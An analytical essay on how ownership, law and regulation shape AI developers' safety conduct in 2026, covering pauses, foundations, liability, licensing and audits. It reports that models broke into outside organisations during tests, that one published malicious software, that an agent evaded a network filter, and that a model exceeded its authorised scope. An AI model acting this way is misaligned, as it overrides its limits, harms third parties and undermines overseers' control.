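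Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they would stop only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. The proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

Anthropic also privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it hard for anyone else to impose a pause. As Wiblin describes the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to stop training. The Secretary would have to apply to a single court in Washington and show that the risk was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving more discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it, but he thinks the company could have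 left states free to act. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that limits state laws. Anthropic's trust, which can replace most of the directors, did not stop the company from proposing this, though we don't know whether the trustees saw the draft.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Companies that had weakened their promises still stopped some of their work in 2026.

| Company | What it did | What came before |
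|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training aimed at releasing its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Paused some riskier training for several weeks and halted outside hacking tests | Its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI | Paused further training and use of tools by its most capable models in September | An agent got past a network filter during training |
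| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Meta | Delayed a model in its Muse series | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg |

The first two entries come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Press Trust of India reported the September pause, Reuters reported the shelved model, and ETV Bharat reported Zuckerberg's remarks.

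Meta delayed a model despite having neither a charity nor a trust, so a company evidently doesn't need either one to take that step. Anthropic paused certain kinds of training six months after dropping its promise to pause even if other developers didn't, which suggests that the presence or absence of a written promise is a poor guide to a company's conduct. But this pause was a much smaller step than halting the development of a model.

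We don't know exactly what these decisions cost OpenAI. It had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. If GPT-6.1 had been due on 1 October, OpenAI went about seven weeks without a new top model. That is a real loss in a fast-moving market, but a much smaller one than abandoning the product would have been.

A company interested only in profit might have made the same decisions. Customers do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and by September OpenAI also faced investigations and the threat of lawsuits. The decisions would be better evidence of concern for the public if the dangerous models had threatened only people who were not customers.

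Some limits on releases came from the US government rather than the companies. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government asked it to. The Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. A delayed or restricted release is therefore not always evidence of corporate restraint.

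### Break-ins during tests

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all entered outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

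These incidents show that a protective legal form is not enough to keep tests contained. They can't show which form contains tests best, because a count of incidents ignores how much testing each company does. Suppose one developer runs 10,000 hacking tests and has four break-ins, while another runs 100 and has one. The first has four times as many incidents, but the second's tests are 25 times as likely to lead to a break-in. More capable models may also escape more often, so a company could look safe just because its models are less capable.

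The count also depends on whether companies check their old tests for breaches and honestly report what they find. Hugging Face revealed the attack on its systems before OpenAI said its models were responsible, whereas Anthropic announced its three breaches itself, though months after the first.

### The pull of capital

Lévesque attributes the companies' similar behaviour to the cost of AI. According to figures she cites, OpenAI lost about $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Anthropic lost only about four cents per dollar in the first nine months of 2026, but Mowshowitz thinks it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Even with the money from its share offering, it has only about a quarter of that amount. The rest has to come from future customers and investors.

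Commitments on this scale make delays expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.7 billion a month over those nine months. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $370 million in sales. If costs stayed the same, a delay of three and a half months would be enough to double the nine-month operating loss.

OpenAI is under similar pressure. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters reported that month that the company was seeking at least $30 billion more from investors.

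The need to raise money from investors can't fully explain why some of the five companies are less careful about safety than others. Alphabet and Meta have advertising businesses that can pay for much of their AI, yet the institute's reviewers rated both companies below OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet alone planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Alphabet and Meta may fear losing their existing customers to rivals, or their leaders may worry less about the risks.

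### Does "amoral drift" explain what happened?

Hart and Zingales's remedies for "amoral drift" towards profit take power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or letting a charitable board control the company. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted such remedies but will drift anyway:

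1. The companies weakened shareholders, whom corporate law scholars usually see as the main threat to a social mission.
2. They still depend on scarce researchers and on large technology companies that supply money and computing power.
3. They give these people and companies a stake in future profits, which turns them into "superstakeholders".
4. Superstakeholders can threaten to leave or withhold what the company needs, so they can push it towards profit whoever elects the directors.

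The chapter therefore recommends paying attention to everyone who holds a stake in the profits, not only to traditional shareholders.

Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 fits this argument very well, because staff and Microsoft defeated a board that shareholders could not remove. But the argument was partly based on that episode, so the events of 2026 are a fairer test.

The weakened promises to pause fit the prediction that companies will drift, but they don't support the explanation that drift happens because superstakeholders defeat a company's charity or trust. Alphabet and Meta had no such charity or trust, and they weakened their promises too. Fear of falling behind competitors explains all four cases more simply, and some of the companies gave competition as their reason.

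Employees have also pushed in the opposite direction to the chapter's prediction, for example by signing the July letter calling for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz.

The pauses are harder to interpret. They show that drift has not removed all restraint, and nothing like OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt followed them. But they were short and came after embarrassing incidents, when even someone who cared only about the share price might have wanted to pause and fix the problem. A stronger test would be a long delay that protected outsiders but lost customers to a rival and made employees' shares fall. If staff and suppliers accepted that, it would be strong evidence against the chapter's prediction.

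### What can five companies show?

Five companies are enough to refute some sweeping claims. Meta's delay shows that a company does not need a special structure to hold back a model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins show that such a structure does not always keep dangerous models under control. If Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract for the reasons it stated, companies do not always choose money.

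Five companies are too few to measure how much legal form matters. The two public benefit corporations rank first and second in the institute's index, but a random ordering would put them there one time in ten. Also, only one company, Anthropic, has a trust, and only one is under a charity, so we can't separate the effect of either arrangement from the company's other characteristics.

Even a much clearer ranking would not show whether a company's structure led to its concern for safety or the other way round. Anthropic's founders chose an unusual structure because they were worried about AI, and they might have been just as careful in an ordinary corporation. Products also affect the comparison, because Meta runs social networks used by children and so faces complaints about child safety that a company selling mainly to businesses largely avoids.

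The differences may also shrink for reasons unrelated to company law. A White House task force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has begun to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. If Alphabet and Anthropic both become more careful in 2027, the auditors may be the reason.

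Comparing a company before and after it changes its structure avoids some of these problems. OpenAI, for example, kept the same chief executive when it changed its structure in October 2025. But its models became much more capable over the following year, so a rise in dangerous incidents would not show that the new structure was worse.

Records of how particular decisions were made would be more useful evidence. Whitehead notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the standards for good governance on paper, so it matters whether anyone used the powers a structure gave them. For GPT-6.1 Astra, we would need to know who first proposed shelving it, whether the managers agreed, and whether the Foundation's committee would have stopped the release if the managers hadn't agreed.

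## Would another kind of owner do better?

Investors hold shares in all five AI developers compared so far, so the comparison can't show how a developer would behave under a different kind of owner. Charities, employees, customers and governments own or help control large organisations in other industries. None of them has run an AI developer at today's costs, but their records elsewhere suggest which problems a change of owner would solve.

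### Companies that a foundation owns

A founder who wants his company to stay independent after his death can give his shares to a foundation, which has no owners and must use its money for the purposes in its charter. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes how this works in Denmark, where foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. The founder cannot take the gift back. The foundation's board usually chooses its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and appoints the company's directors. A government agency can replace a foundation's board but cannot interfere in business decisions.

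A company owned by a charity may still pursue profit. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, argue that the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its company to pay for grants, so the company tries to make money much as its competitors do. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, originally controlled the business to shape what it did. Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved OpenAI towards the Novo Nordisk model.

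Foundations of this type can press hard for sales. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors said they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, which held 77% of the votes and thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the US market. Earlier, in 2017, the company agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle US claims that its sales staff had played down a required warning about a possible cancer risk from its diabetes drug Victoza.

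A foundation that wants to keep control cannot sell many voting shares. Foundation-owned companies used to sell shares with few votes instead, but Thomsen reports that large investors have refused to buy new ones in recent decades. SpaceX's listing shows that investors will still accept such shares in a company they want badly enough. The difficulty of selling shares may partly explain why foundation-owned companies grow more slowly. In Denmark, they grew by 4.8% a year between 2000 and 2012, while other companies grew by 6.7%.

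Foundation-owned companies do seem to last longer. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studied 394 such companies in Denmark and estimated that 30% survive beyond age 40, compared with 10% of other companies. Founders often set up the foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, so these figures leave out companies that failed too early to get one. But even among companies that reached 30, 80% of the ordinary ones had gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

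Cautious founders may be more likely to choose a foundation. One study in Thomsen's review compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't, and found no significant difference in performance afterwards. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) examined 296 listed companies from around the world and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well financially as their peers. The Carlsberg Foundation helped pay for that research, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation endows Thomsen's professorship, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Center for Enterprise Foundations*. These ties are no reason to dismiss the findings, but more studies by researchers without them would be useful.

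The evidence on harm to outsiders is thinner. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that listed foundation-owned companies get higher environmental and social ratings, but these ratings are not counts of accidents. Foundation-owned companies also borrow less. In the Danish data, their owners' money funded 52% of assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies. If a developer with $100 billion of assets followed that pattern, its owners would have $52 billion to lose in a disaster rather than $42 billion. The extra $10 billion at stake would make them slightly more careful, but it is small compared with a possible loss of $1,000 billion.

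Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership does not suit every company, because a foundation-owned company has to pay for much of its growth from its own income. By that test, Alphabet would be a better candidate than OpenAI or Anthropic. US law is another obstacle. Since 1969, it has taxed private foundations that hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares, counting shares held by people connected with them. The tax can reach 200% of the excess. Charities not classed as private foundations face few such limits.

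### Employees as directors, and members as owners

Employees can share control of a company without owning it, an arrangement known as codetermination. In Germany, they elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. Shareholders can still win a tied vote in the larger companies, because their representatives can choose the chairman, who has a casting vote.

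Employees' representatives mainly want secure jobs, good pay and safe workplaces. Shareholders still supply the money, and many economists expected them to supply less if workers could use their seats to claim more of the return. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Before August 1994, German law gave employees a third of the board seats even in many small stock corporations. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but left the rule in place for older ones. The researchers could therefore:

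1. Compare corporations formed shortly before the reform, which had to keep their worker directors, with those formed shortly after it.
2. Make the same comparison among limited liability companies, a different legal form that the reform did not affect.
3. Subtract the second difference from the first, so that they did not mistake the effect of a company's age for the effect of its board.

In one study, companies with worker directors built up more capital and outsourced less work. Having worker directors did not raise wages, and the researchers found no clear effect on profits. The fear that worker directors drive away investment therefore looks exaggerated, at least where they hold a minority of the seats. The study did not measure harm to people outside the companies.

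An employee elected to an AI developer's board could tell the other members about a dangerous test result before managers toned it down. But employees may also protect a product that pays their wages. Employees' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the shareholders' votes, while the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Companies can also avoid the requirement to put employees on a board. Thomsen reports that the supermarket chains Aldi and Lidl have divided their German shops among small regional partnerships, which are exempt.

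The members of a cooperative, who may be its workers, customers or suppliers, own the business and usually have one vote each. The cooperative serves its members and is funded by their contributions, retained profits and loans. Norwegian savings banks were similar in that they had no shareholders and their depositors helped choose the people who ran them. According to a study in Thomsen's review, they earned 0.88% a year on their assets between 1985 and 2002, while shareholder-owned banks earned 0.32%. They did especially well in the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 because they had taken fewer financial risks.

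Banks can fund their growth from deposits, but an AI developer has to buy computing power before it has a model to sell. Raising $80 billion from 5,000 worker-members would take $16 million from each. Raising it from 100 million customer-members would take $800 from each, which is still far more than most people would pay to join. The members might also vote to release a model early, because the harm could fall on non-members, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals use the model to attack.

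### A veto for the public

A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions but usually carries little claim on profits. A purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to look after money for particular people, could hold one. Since 2008, Delaware has allowed such trusts to last forever, even if their aim is not charitable. The clothing company Patagonia uses a related arrangement. Eldar and Ørberg explain that a non-profit receives Patagonia's profits, while a purpose trust controls the company to keep it to its environmental aims.

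An AI developer could combine a golden share with a panel of ordinary citizens:

1. The company's charter creates one share that can block the release of any model with specified dangerous abilities, and can block changes to that power.
2. A purpose trust holds the share. Its trustees have their own technical staff and see the test results directly.
3. A panel of citizens, chosen by lot, appoints the trustees, questions them in public and can dismiss them.

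Investors would keep the profits and most of the votes, so the company could raise money much as Anthropic does, perhaps at a somewhat lower price. The panel would also address one of Fried and Reiter's objections to Anthropic's trust, which is that its guardians appoint themselves.

None of the five developers has tried this, but others have tried parts of it. An Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters voted in 2018 to change the constitution. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends democratic oversight of AI as a safer way to spread control than letting anyone download the most capable models.

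A larger random panel is more likely to reflect public opinion. If 60% of the public would oppose a release, a random panel of 12 has about a 67% chance of containing a majority against it, while a panel of 100 has about a 97% chance. But a panel of any size would have to rely on experts to explain the danger, and whoever chose those experts could influence its decision. A panel from one country would also not represent people elsewhere whom the model might harm.

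A golden share can also serve aims other than safety. The US government took one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, then threatened a veto to keep a plant in Illinois running. An AI developer's charter would have to define precisely which dangers justify a veto, or the veto might be used to save jobs or settle political disputes.

### Public laboratories

A government could own the developer outright. The US Department of Energy, for example, owns Los Alamos and other national laboratories, though contractors run most of them. Elected politicians set the aims, and taxpayers provide the money. Supporters argue that such a laboratory would answer to voters and would not need to release a model early for revenue. It might also protect its models better from theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that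 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

National laboratories have produced much good science, but secrecy can also hide the dangers they create. In December 1949, the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the surrounding area as part of a military experiment. Residents learned about it only in 1986, when the government published the documents. Nobody did this for profit, yet officials still hid the danger from the people it threatened, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl.

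A government laboratory would also find it harder to refuse military work. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's demands, but the head of a national laboratory would probably have had to comply or resign.

Several governments could instead own an AI laboratory together, following the model of CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and contributes according to its national income. CERN's founding agreement rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. Supporters of a similar laboratory for AI think it could give more countries a say and end the race between its members.

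CERN is a great success, but its approach would be harder to apply to AI for three reasons. First, CERN approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Second, CERN's yearly budget is below $2 billion, less than a hundredth of what Alphabet alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Third, publishing everything could be dangerous because, as Seger and colleagues point out, users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. A "CERN for AI" would therefore have to keep some results secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check its work.

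A joint laboratory can also end up reviewing itself. When people worried that the collider might create dangerous black holes, CERN asked five physicists to assess the risk, and four of them worked at CERN. As far as anyone can tell, they were right that the collider was safe, but a similar review of a dangerous AI model would need to be more independent.

The countries whose rivalry matters most may refuse to join an international body that owns powerful AI. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

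Belfield's proposal needs less agreement. The United States, its allies and AI companies would train the most advanced models together at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, bring in the remaining projects and eventually negotiate with adversaries. Members would get access to scarce AI chips. Belfield argues that this could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or a single state. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train strong models with far less computing power, because small groups could then work outside the partnership.

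Merging developers would leave fewer people who could make the same mistake. With the error rates used earlier, a single partnership would release 20% of bad models, compared with 67% for five separate firms. The effect on the race is less clear. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two very hostile teams can be almost as likely to cause a disaster as five less hostile teams. If an American-led partnership made its rivalry with China more hostile, most of the benefit of having fewer teams could disappear.

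A single project would also concentrate power. A president who controlled the only leading AI system in the alliance could use it against political opponents, who would have no comparable system. Competing companies have many faults, but employees who object can move between them, and outsiders can compare one company's claims with another's. Allied governments could make abuse harder if each had a veto and its own inspectors, although more vetoes would slow down fixes to a dangerous model.

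### Taking profit out of AI

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) call for a deeper change than a new owner. They argue that society cannot expect AI to serve human wellbeing while the economy that develops it aims for endless growth. They would treat AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together, rather than a product that companies own. They favour tools over agents that act by themselves, and would cap the use of natural resources because they expect efficiency gains to increase production rather than reduce resource use.

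They also claim that building very advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training the AI itself to pursue exponential growth. This does not follow, because a company can want growth and still train its model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A better reason to worry is that companies are under pressure to sell sooner and to sell more capable agents.

A commons would still need money. It could charge its users, and Anthropic's small operating loss suggests that fees could cover most of the running costs. But a developer has to pay for computing power years before the fees come in, and a commons could not offer investors a share of future profits. If the US government paid instead, matching Alphabet's planned spending of about $200 billion a year would cost roughly $1,500 per American household each year.

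O'Neill and colleagues could answer that AI costs so much partly because companies are racing, and that a society content with smaller models would need to spend less. That is reasonable if every developer slows down. If only one does, it may find plenty of users for its safer tools, but other developers will still build the most dangerous models.

### What each owner would fix

| Owner | What it would reduce | What it would add |
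|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The threat of takeovers | Slower fundraising, and a board that chooses its own successors |
| Investors, with worker directors | Warnings that never reach the board | Directors with a stake in protecting jobs |
| Cooperative | Pressure from outside investors | A severe shortage of capital |
| Investors, with a public veto | Releases that only insiders approve | Delays, and a panel that relies on others' expertise |
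| National laboratory | The need for early revenue | Secrecy and pressure to do military work |
| Joint laboratory | The race between member states | Slow decisions |
| Allied partnership | The race between allied companies, and weak security | Concentrated power, and perhaps a sharper race with outsiders |
| Commons | The pressure to sell and grow | Dependence on public money |

Foundations, worker directors and cooperatives mostly change which insiders make the decisions. The hospital's patients would have a say only through the public veto or a government, and a government may have its own reasons to hurry.

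Some of these arrangements would work better together. A director elected by employees could pass test results to the trustees who hold the public's veto, so they would not have to rely on the chief executive's summary. Since investors could still own the rest of the company, this combination would be much easier to fund than a public laboratory. But a rival without such a veto could release a similar model while the trustees were deciding.

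## Can outside rules make a profit-seeking developer safe enough?

Unlike one company's veto, which cannot stop its rivals, a law can bind every developer it covers, whoever owns them. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine puts most of his trust in such laws. He treats AI as the latest in a long line of profitable and dangerous products, including tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded petrol and PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes DuPont's C8.

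Strine uses this history to argue against the idea that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's claims. Companies pay dividends every year, while the victims of a slow poison may not sue for decades. Someone who held DuPont shares through the 1980s and sold them in 2000 kept her gains and paid nothing towards the later settlements.

He does not think executives are unusually wicked. He compares business to a football match with a weak referee, where by the second half even the cleanest players commit fouls to survive.

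Strine's examples are all disasters, so they can't show how often new technology goes wrong. Some also happened in regulated industries, such as the one involving OxyContin, which US regulators had approved. The examples are therefore a better argument for good rules than for rules in general.

### Who writes the rules?

Friedman told companies to make money within the rules of the game, but a company can also make money by changing the rules. Suppose a proposed law would force the hypothetical developer to buy its $2 billion-a-year safeguard, at a net cost to the company of $1.5 billion a year. If $50 million of lobbying cut the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the company would expect to save $150 million in the first year alone. The public would lose more if the law failed, since the safeguard leaves society $3 billion a year better off. But that is only about $23 per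 American household, and few households would spend an afternoon fighting for it. Lobbying is legal, so Friedman's test gives the executive no reason to avoid it.

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, US companies have also been free to spend their own money on election campaigns, as long as they act independently of the candidates. Strine thinks most of this money is meant to weaken regulation. He would let a company spend on politics only under a plan that a large majority of its shareholders had approved. He would also ban corporate gifts to partisan committees and make directors confirm that recipients' views fit the company's stated values.

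The AI industry is already putting money into US elections. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Strine's limits would apply to Anthropic's gift but not to Brockman's, because Brockman gave his own money. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's votes would provide much of the support needed to approve any plan.

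Developers have sometimes backed regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But supporting a law is not always a sacrifice. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow safety policies, which Anthropic already had. A company may also support a weak national law to override stricter state ones. It would be more telling if a developer backed a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

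### What would make the company buy the safeguard?

Suppose the law requires the safeguard, and the hypothetical developer has revenue of $40 billion a year and makes $12 billion a year in profit from the model. The table shows how much the company would save each year by obeying the law if the authorities always caught violations and imposed one maximum fine a year.

| Rule | Saving from obeying | Does it spend the $2 billion? |
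|---|---|---|
| Liability for accidents only | $0.5 billion | No |
| Liability and Illinois's highest fine, $3 million | Just over $0.5 billion | No |
| Liability and the EU's highest fine, 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.7 billion | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $1,000 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Liability and a licence it would otherwise lose | $12.5 billion | Yes |

Only full insurance and the licence persuade a board that cares about nothing but profit. The licence would work even if the authorities were often slow or lenient, because the company would obey whenever its chance of losing the licence was above 12.5%.

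American fines are much smaller. At its average revenue for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would bring in enough to cover a $3 million fine in about 36 minutes.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine these developers from August 2026, but the threat of losing the European market may worry them more.

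Strine wants companies to be strictly liable, at least at first, when their AI injures someone, because a person hit by a driverless car would struggle to prove that its software behaved unreasonably. Companies might later be allowed to defend themselves by showing reliable evidence that their systems were safe. If the company responsible could not pay, he would make its parent companies pay and, if necessary, the individual investors behind them.

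This would largely end limited liability for AI accidents. In the example, $900 billion of damage would remain unpaid after the company had lost everything, so someone with $1,000 of shares could owe another $9,000. Investors would have a strong reason to ask about safeguards, but also a reason to sell their shares to people who could never pay. The rule would be easier to apply to a rich company that puts its riskiest business into a subsidiary with few assets.

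Dean Ball, a policy researcher, objects to making developers pay for harm their customers cause. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. He argues that because intelligence is useful for almost every crime, a court could call almost any misuse of AI foreseeable. He also thinks lawsuits are a wasteful and unpredictable way to compensate people. Only about half of the money reaches victims, and in the 1980s uncertainty over lawsuits left vaccine makers, day care centres and town governments struggling to get insurance.

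The phone comparison is imperfect because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can often detect a request for hacking help and refuse it. Ball also accepts that a developer should probably pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. The attack on Hugging Face, a year later, was a similar harm. Ball's disagreement with Strine is therefore mostly about misuse by customers.

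Nuclear power shows the limits of compulsory insurance. US reactor owners must buy private cover and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, less than 2% of the loss in the example. A similar fund for AI would give every developer a reason to worry about the most careless one, but developers probably could not buy the full cover in the table at any price.

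### Permission before release

In 1937, a US drug company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) tells this story to argue for licensing AI, with a procedure based on the way the US aviation regulator, the FAA, approves new types of aircraft:

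1. A developer planning a very large training run applies for permission, estimates how capable the model will become and shows how it will keep the model secure.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, it lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. The regulator sets conditions for using and monitoring the released model.

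The regulator would act as an independent second reviewer. With the error rates used earlier, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five firms releases a bad model. If a regulator had to approve any release, judged the danger once for all five firms, and missed 20% of bad models, the chance would fall to about 13%. The regulator would also block some good models.

*Certified Safe* supports the aviation comparison by counting only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, after the paper was published, but the record is still very good. But the FAA also approved the 737 MAX, and AI would be harder to certify because nobody yet knows which experiments would prove a model safe. A developer could also use an unapproved model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so requiring a licence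 to sell them would not have prevented the attack. Requiring permission before training and inspections during it might have helped.

### Reports and audits

US states have chosen lighter rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report critical incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), companies have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or 24 hours in all three if people are in imminent danger. California also lets the public report incidents, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), so a victim need not wait for the developer to report one.

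These laws cover a narrow range of harm. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and a developer might have to report a similar attack only if its model had deceived its controllers in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Illinois will also require quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, which could reveal trouble earlier.

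Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million. The audits start in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

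The audit checks whether the developer obeyed the law, which largely means following a policy that the developer wrote. A developer could therefore pass by promising little. The developer also chooses its auditor and decides whether to rehire it. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 while approving accounts that hid Enron's debts.

California's AB 1405 deals with part of this problem by creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, registered auditors may not accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, or punish their own employees for whistleblowing. The state can remove auditors who break the rules.

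An audit matters to directors who care only about profit because it makes them more likely to get caught. If it raises the chance of discovery from 10% to 80%, the expected cost of a $1.2 billion fine rises from $120 million to $960 million. The expected cost of a $3 million fine rises from $300,000 to $2.4 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. Illinois will have audits, but the larger fines are in the EU.

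### Private regulators

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and proposes competing private ones:

1. A government commission licenses several private organisations to write safety standards and check that developers meet them.
2. Each developer can choose to join one of these organisations, which audits it every year.
3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model cannot sue its developer, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
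4. A private regulator can withdraw this protection from a developer, and the commission can withdraw the private regulator's licence.

Private regulators might compete by inventing better tests, but also by being lenient. To discourage leniency, Ball proposes that when a lax regulator loses its licence, every developer it covers loses protection from lawsuits, even those that did nothing wrong. This should lead developers to avoid regulators with a bad reputation.

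Whether this works depends on how often the commission would use its power. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $300 million a year, and the protection is worth $2 billion. The developer will prefer the lenient regulator unless it expects at least a 15% chance each year of losing the protection. Ball wants the commission to revoke licences only for serious misconduct, so the chance may be lower. If most of the industry joined one regulator, the commission might also hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. The protection is worth least to a company with too few assets to pay its victims anyway, so some of the riskiest developers would have little reason to join.

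California has passed a much weaker version of this idea. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, and tech trade associations opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version that might have protected certified developers from liability. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Victims therefore keep their right to sue, but developers have less reason to take part. Nobody has to hire a state-approved verifier, and developers that do can still pick and pay their own. The state has until 2028 to decide how it will choose which verifiers to approve.

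### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements. It also does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

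The companies aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A board interested only in profit could do all this but choose an undemanding auditor and ignore the findings, without breaking any new law.

The accord might still affect lawsuits. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. A jury in a negligence case might ask why a developer lacked an auditor when its rivals had one.

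The board committees also need people who understand the technology. Strine complains that US boards value independence too far above industry knowledge. Most of Enron's directors were respectable, but they apparently did not know that the company was using its own shares to hedge against a fall in its share price. Strine wants such committees to include directors with relevant expertise, and he wants staff to show them how the company's AI works.

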